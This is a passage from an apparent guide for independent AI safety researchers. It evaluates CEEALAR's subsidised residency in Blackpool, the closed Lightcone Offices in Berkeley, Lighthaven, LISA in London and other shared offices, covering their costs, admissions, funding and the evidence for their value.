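A rise of 106% means that residents got more than twice as much done, as if a 40-hour week had produced 82 hours of work. This is a remarkable result, but the evidence for it is weak. The appeal doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the wording of the question, or say whether 106% is a mean, which a few very high answers could raise. Residents also have to estimate how much they would have done if they hadn't stayed at CEEALAR. They do this in a compulsory survey at the end of their stay, and CEEALAR's *End of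 Stay Report* says on its first page that their answers provide the evidence it needs "to secure continued support", which gives grateful residents an obvious reason to answer generously.

The figure may also measure the value of free time more than the value of Blackpool. Someone who would otherwise have worked full-time could truthfully report doing several times as much research, but a cash grant might have had the same effect. In CEEALAR's *Our Alumni*, one resident, Alexandra, estimates a gain of at least eight hours a week, or 20% of a 40-hour week, while another, Ouro, doubted that they could have done half as much anywhere else.

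Outcomes after people leave matter more, but the data on them are patchy. In 2023 CEEALAR's operations manager estimated that, of about 200 past guests whose later work the centre knew something about, at least half were still working on EA causes, and that at least a third of those could not have started or continued that work without CEEALAR. That would be about 33 people, or one in six of the 200. The manager apologised for the lack of concrete data, and guests who stay in touch are probably more likely to have stayed in the field.

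CEEALAR now says it has incubated more than six organisations and 100 long-term projects. It also lists career changes, such as a data scientist who became a research engineer at the UK AI Security Institute and a software engineer who became a research scholar at GovAI, an AI policy institute. If accurate, these are real steps into the field, but the accounts are anonymous and CEEALAR picked them, so they can't show how often a stay leads to such a job. The trustees aim for 50% of grantees to go on to develop careers focused on the public benefit, but their annual reports don't give the actual rate.

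The best-known success is ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. CEEALAR considers ML4Good plausibly its largest counterfactual impact, and can fairly claim to have helped the organisation, though not to have created it. The organisers of ML4Good UK met at the centre and ran that project with its support. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation, which had an 18-month grant for 18 bootcamps. In the discussion of the 2025 appeal, CEEALAR first wrote that ML4Good's co-founders had met in Blackpool and that the organisation was conceived, founded and incubated with its support, but it later corrected this.

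CEEALAR planned to follow up with alumni after 6, 12 and 24 months. It could get better evidence without spending much by also following applicants who narrowly missed a place and comparing their careers with those of residents.

### Blackpool and shared living

Donors have long asked whether people lose out by living far from the rest of the field. On Manifund, Cillian Crosson called Blackpool a much less desirable place to live than London, and Austin Chen's main complaint was that people in the San Francisco Bay Area couldn't easily visit. Blackpool is about four hours from London and 60 to 90 minutes from Manchester and Liverpool.

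CEEALAR replied that Blackpool is much closer to London and Oxford than the places many of its guests come from. This is a good answer for researchers from countries with few AI safety jobs, but not for those who could afford to live in London. David Moss, who moved to Blackpool for over a year largely because of the hotel, said he would choose it over London even if the cost were the same. Some residents also like having few distractions.

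A resident who falls out with the managers could lose a home, a desk and most of their local friends at once. In the discussion of the appeal, a friend of Ujvari's acknowledged that combining a home and a workplace can make relationships difficult, but knew of no serious incident and said the living and working areas were well separated. In 2023 CEEALAR said its more serious failures had mostly affected staff, through burnout. Both accounts come from people close to the centre. The charity has complaints and safeguarding policies, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, and they are worth reading before moving in.

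### Open residencies or structured fellowships

For 2026, CEEALAR planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people, with mentors and talks, and two hackathons of one to two weeks. Its appeal asked readers whether to prioritise structured programmes like these over open residencies, in which people pursue their own projects.

Supporters of open residencies argued that the field already has plenty of fellowships but, as one wrote, lacks somewhere to work "without constantly performing for funders". They thought CEEALAR should host as many people as cheaply as it can and accept that some will lose focus, because a few exceptional residents would justify the cost of the rest. Cooper thought the hotel would lose much of what made it different if it gave up open stays, but accepted that it might have to offer what funders would support.

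Those in favour of structure thought it would help recent graduates and career changers, who often find it hard to organise their own time. They also argued that a fellowship is easier to explain to funders. CEEALAR agreed, and said that subsidised housing for self-directed people sounds vague and is hard to evaluate. One commenter wanted CEEALAR to try structured programmes but worried that the fellowship might become an inferior copy of MATS, a competitive programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Another commenter, who offered MATS's support for a Blackpool version, welcomed such copies because they give people who narrowly miss a place at MATS another way to prove themselves.

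The two sides are closer than they looked in the poll. A three-month fellowship for 10 to 15 people would use 30 to 45 resident-months, or 13% to 19% of a year's total with 20 residents. It would displace open residents only while it ran, and fewer of them if CEEALAR used its spare rooms. A fixed cohort would also make it much easier to compare fellows with unsuccessful applicants. One fellowship a year therefore seems worth trying, as long as the centre keeps most of its places open.

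### Whether the centre will stay open

CEEALAR has come close to running out of money more than once. In late 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its largest donor, turned it down, and CEEALAR had less than four months' runway. Colbourn offered to match up to £25,000 of donations. With just over a month left, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made an emergency grant, and the EA Infrastructure Fund then paid for another year. By July 2024 CEEALAR had about a year and a half of runway.

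The trustees wrote in August 2025 that operating costs were covered until the middle of 2026. Three months later, CEEALAR had about four months of funding left, which would have run out around March. Higher spending could explain the change, since money that lasts ten months at the 2024 rate of £13,800 a month lasts only six at the £22,500 a month planned for 2026. CEEALAR also needed £30,000 because the original roof of its 19th-century building was at risk of collapse. Its Manifund page shows $3,226 raised, including gifts from earlier years, towards a $150,000 goal.

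The centre expected to be open well after March 2026. It was due to host a four-day hackathon for AISafety.com that September, with free rooms and meals for participants. That booking doesn't show who was paying for the centre or whether the roof had been repaired. Applicants should ask about both before giving up a tenancy, and get any promise of a long stay in writing.

A funder can ask for CEEALAR's accounts for the year to October 2025, which were due by the end of August 2026 and should show how much money it had left just before its appeal. An independent examiner found no material concerns in the previous year's accounts, but the trustees disclosed that one person could still get around the bank's two-signature rule by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. A funder should check whether they have fixed this.

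## Shared offices in Berkeley, London and elsewhere

A researcher who already has housing may need only a place to work. Any coworking company will rent them a desk, but the people around them will probably work in unrelated fields. A shared research office seats them with other people working on AI safety, and the operator usually provides meals, meeting rooms and talks.

When Fox, Brozowski and colleagues announced LISA, the shared office they founded in London, they gave everyday examples of its benefits. Someone nearby can help set up machine-learning software or spend ten minutes looking for holes in a new idea. Researchers can also discuss sensitive findings without strangers overhearing. An office with enough people also attracts speakers, and LISA's early guests included Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

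Contact with employers may matter more to someone whose grant ends in a year. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute have all hired LISA residents. But LISA prefers people with a good research record, and some residents would have found such jobs anyway.

### Why offices turn people away

People join a shared office largely for the other members, so each admission changes what the office offers everyone else. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) describes how a large shared office in Berkeley chose its members. The team invited people whose work on existential risk it respected, and people and organisations in good standing in effective altruism, such as those with major funding. It excluded anyone it thought many others would find repellent or frightening, and anyone who had broken important norms, for example by lying.

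Both men came to regret how they had applied these rules. Ben Pace wrote that for a year he had chosen people mainly by their good standing, and that this had increasingly let in people whose motives and work he doubted. Oliver Habryka thought he had probably made a terrible mistake by giving in to social pressure to exclude interesting people who were slightly awkward.

LISA's founders planned to admit residents mostly based on a record of good safety research or a convincing reference, and to take advice from a board drawn from its member organisations. The board members can judge technical work, but their role also gives existing tenants a say in who joins, which could count against someone with an unfamiliar approach. A newcomer can best prepare by finding a referee who has worked with them closely, ideally one the office already knows.

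### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the online forum LessWrong, opened the Berkeley offices in August 2021. It rented space from the coworking company WeWork to test demand quickly, and had the offices running within three weeks. At least 100 people had more or less permanent access. Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people, including guests and partygoers, used the offices before they closed on 24 March 2023.

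| Cost | Per month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 | 60% |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | 30% |
| Contractors | $5,000 | 4% |
| Lightcone's own staff ($75,000 a year) | $6,250 | 5% |
| **Total** | **$116,250** | |

At that rate, the offices cost about $1.4m a year, or roughly $1,160 a month for each of 100 regular members. The monthly cost per member is nearly four-fifths of what CEEALAR plans to spend on a resident in 2026, which includes a bedroom. Habryka thought the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be because Lightcone avoided a long lease so that it could leave within two months. A cheaper lease would have cut the total to about $93,000 a month.

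Lightcone had planned to move the offices to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel it had bought. In January 2023 it told members that it would close the offices instead.

Habryka's main reason was his doubt about the communities the offices supported, and it had little to do with how well the offices worked. He had supported the offices because he assumed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping them grow was good. He already doubted this when FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX was a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and Habryka thought the dishonesty behind it was close to normal in the wider community.

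Habryka also feared that people concerned about AI risk were speeding up AI development. They had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety researchers had also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He guessed that this had made AI easier to sell and drawn in a great deal of investment. If he was right, the more productive an office made such researchers, the more harm it could do. He could no longer justify projects that "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

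Pace shared many of these worries and also had practical complaints. He needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at the offices, and ideally half, to understand how they were doing, but Lightcone's other site also needed attention. Once the team had promised people desks, it had little room to experiment. It had hosted many MATS participants for two and a half months each, but Pace would have preferred to meet people at a four-day workshop and then invest in the best of them. Members also did less for one another than he had hoped. There were exceptions, such as a series of maths talks, but he saw few new joint projects except between people who already had a long history together.

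### Whether offices like this help the field

One reader replied that the organisations using the offices had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders, so their work would continue much as before. If so, closing the offices did little to slow the field. It did free Lightcone's staff for other work, which was Pace's main aim. He later said he had mostly thought the offices were worth supporting, but the team could do something greater.

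Another reader, who had been there during a summer with MATS, estimated that they had learned alignment research more than three times as fast as before, when they had no other alignment researchers around them. MATS also provides mentors and a cohort, so the office can't account for all of the gain. The estimate also comes from someone learning the field, and an experienced researcher might gain much less. Fox and colleagues state flatly that people working alone are less productive, but offer no measurements. But Habryka knew many people who said they thought more clearly after getting away from Berkeley, though he wasn't sure their work had improved.

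Several replies challenged Habryka's view of the field. One argued that if AI is fairly easy to make safe, the extra safety research is worth more than any AI progress it causes. If the problem is very hard, the research achieves little but still speeds up AI. Habryka's case depends far more on how hard the problem is than on office amenities. His reasoning also applies to cash grants for the same people, so a funder who already pays for AI safety research has in effect rejected his argument, at least for the people they support.

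For that funder, Pace's complaints and the price are more relevant. One commenter suggested that the offices might have been somewhat good but not worth their cost. The commenter mistook the annual staff figure for a monthly one and so put the cost at $185,000 a month, but the suggestion is still reasonable at $116,250 a month. Lightcone could have tested it by charging members and seeing who stayed.

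### Lighthaven

Lightcone turned the hotel into Lighthaven, a venue mainly for conferences, workshops and residential programmes. Habryka and Pace still believed in bringing people together in person, but changed whom they supported and how. In early 2025 the team said it now charged for most things because free desks had encouraged flattery and other odd behaviour towards the people who gave them out. Lighthaven also brings in people from neighbouring communities, whereas the old offices mostly served a single community.

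Lightcone put the cost of the renovations at $7m to $8m, including $1.2m for the property next door, and its net operating losses up to that point at about $1.5m. It estimated that keeping the old offices open over the same period would have cost around $2m.

An individual researcher is unlikely to get a desk at Lighthaven. In early 2025 it had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, and the team expected that number to grow very slowly. The realistic way to spend time there is to attend an event or join a programme that has booked the site.

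### LISA in London

LISA opened in September 2023. Its founders chose London because all the main AI companies had offices there, the city had many capable people who couldn't or wouldn't move to California, and UK immigration rules were easier than those in the United States. The Charity Commission lists LISA under its legal name, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, and dates its registration as a charity to 14 January 2025.

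Most of the London Initiative for Safe AI's known funding came from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 for general support in March 2025, after earlier grants of £640,000 for two years of coworking space and £563,600 for general support. The three grants total about £2.47m.

LISA used to offer four kinds of membership: affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation. By December 2025 LISA listed only two.

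| | Visiting member | Organisation member |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Individuals, including those who mainly work elsewhere | Teams applying together |
| Desks | Can reserve coworking space | Can reserve fixed desks, hot desks and, if available, private offices |
| Also includes | Communal areas and the online chat group | Resident privileges and the right to hold events and programmes |

Fixed desks at LISA now come with organisation membership, which is awkward for an independent researcher who wants the same desk every day. They should apply as a visiting member through the form on LISA's membership page, and ask how many days a week they could come and whether LISA still accepts individual residents. Two or three independents working on one project could also ask to join as an organisation. LISA can withdraw any membership at its complete discretion, so members have little protection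 if they fall out with LISA.

The founders' announcement said that LISA hosted a limited number of short-term visitors free and charged long-term residents rates that depended on their circumstances. It encouraged people who couldn't pay to get in touch anyway. Applicants should ask LISA for a current quote before putting a figure in a grant budget. The free membership on LISA's events calendar is only a sign-up for people LISA has already admitted, and doesn't mean desks are free of charge.

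Unaffiliated researchers are a small part of LISA's community. In early 2025 LISA described a mix of resident organisations, training and research programmes, and individuals affiliated with more than 50 other bodies. The organisations included BlueDot and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The programmes included ARENA, LASR Labs and an extension of MATS. The founders' announcement mentioned only "several" funded independent researchers. A programme can bring in a whole cohort at once, so the office may feel different from season to season.

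People new to the field can also apply to the *Saturday AI Safety Studio*, which began meeting at LISA in May 2026 and offers working sessions for up to 15 people per cohort. Applicants fill in a short form, and those on the shortlist have a 15-minute call. The studio lets participants see the building and meet people before applying for membership, but it doesn't provide a weekday desk.

In early 2025, LISA still had no chief executive, and its operations director, Mike Brozowski, and research director, James Fox, were running it. Krzysztof Bar is now chief executive. The office is at 25 Holywell Row, near Old Street station, but Bar says LISA has already outgrown it. According to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026), LISA has agreed to take six floors, totalling 82,000 square feet, in a new building at King's Cross and expects to move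 in during 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently taken large offices nearby.

The new building could hold about 550 to 820 desks at a rough allowance of 100 to 150 square feet each, or fewer if LISA sets aside a floor for events. That should make it easier to get a place. But even at £50 a square foot, a low assumption for new offices in central London, the rent would be £4.1m a year, more than three times the March 2025 grant. Funders may want to ask who has promised to pay it, and prospective members may want to ask whether fees will rise after the move.

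### Other offices open to individuals

The research organisation FAR.AI runs FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley. Individuals and teams can apply. FAR.Labs is the closest replacement for the Lightcone Offices, which Lightcone has closed and where FAR.AI had its main office. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave is also a trustee of LISA, so a good reference from one office may help at the other.

Collider is a shared space for AI safety work in New York. The Foresight Institute, a science non-profit, has hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer working space alongside its grants. Grant applicants should ask about a desk when they apply. All these offices choose their members. Their terms change often, so applicants should get the fee, opening hours and minimum stay in writing.

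A few independent researchers can also rent an office together. When the Lightcone Offices closed, private WeWork offices there cost $1,000 to $6,000 a month, depending on the number of desks. Four people sharing a $3,000 office would pay $750 each. They would lose the talks and most of the chance meetings, but they could choose their officemates and wouldn't need anyone's approval.

### Choosing an office

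A researcher can best judge an office by working there for a week on an ordinary project and noting how many people come in, how often somebody is free to discuss the work, and how much of their own work they finish compared with a normal week at home. Getting two useful criticisms of a draft that week is more informative than reading the office's website. A visit on the day of a big talk makes an office look better than it usually is.

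On the assumptions in the earlier grant budget, a $500-a-month desk adds $550 to the monthly sum a researcher must request, and paying $500 more in rent to live near the office adds about $733. Commuting 45 minutes each way three days a week takes about 19 hours a month. Someone who needs the office only for feedback may do better to live somewhere cheaper and come in one day a week. In London, it makes sense to look for a flat with both King's Cross and Old Street in mind, since the two stations are two stops apart on the Underground.

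Joining an office does not give anyone the right to live or work in the country, although LISA's founders offered residents help with immigration. The same UK visitor rules apply in London as in Blackpool. The United States has its own rules on what visitors may do and who may pay them, so researchers should get advice before booking a long stay in Berkeley, San Francisco or New York.

Researchers have reason to ask a shared office about confidentiality, especially if they work on security flaws or have access to a company's unreleased models. Sharing an office with people in the field is safer than sharing one with strangers, but some of them work for competitors, and members bring guests. Habryka thought that, because of guests, 30% to 50% more people came to the Lightcone Offices than the keycard records showed. A researcher doing confidential work needs a room with a door and a clear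 rule about where guests can go.

It also matters who else will be there during the stay. An interpretability researcher, who studies the inner workings of models, gains little from a room full of policy staff. Funders may be there too, as BlueDot was at LISA in early 2025. Meeting a funder over lunch can help an applicant, but it can also make people reluctant to admit that a project is failing. Members of the Lightcone Offices had about eight weeks' notice of the closure, so anyone moving to another city for a desk should ask how much notice they would get and keep enough money for another desk.
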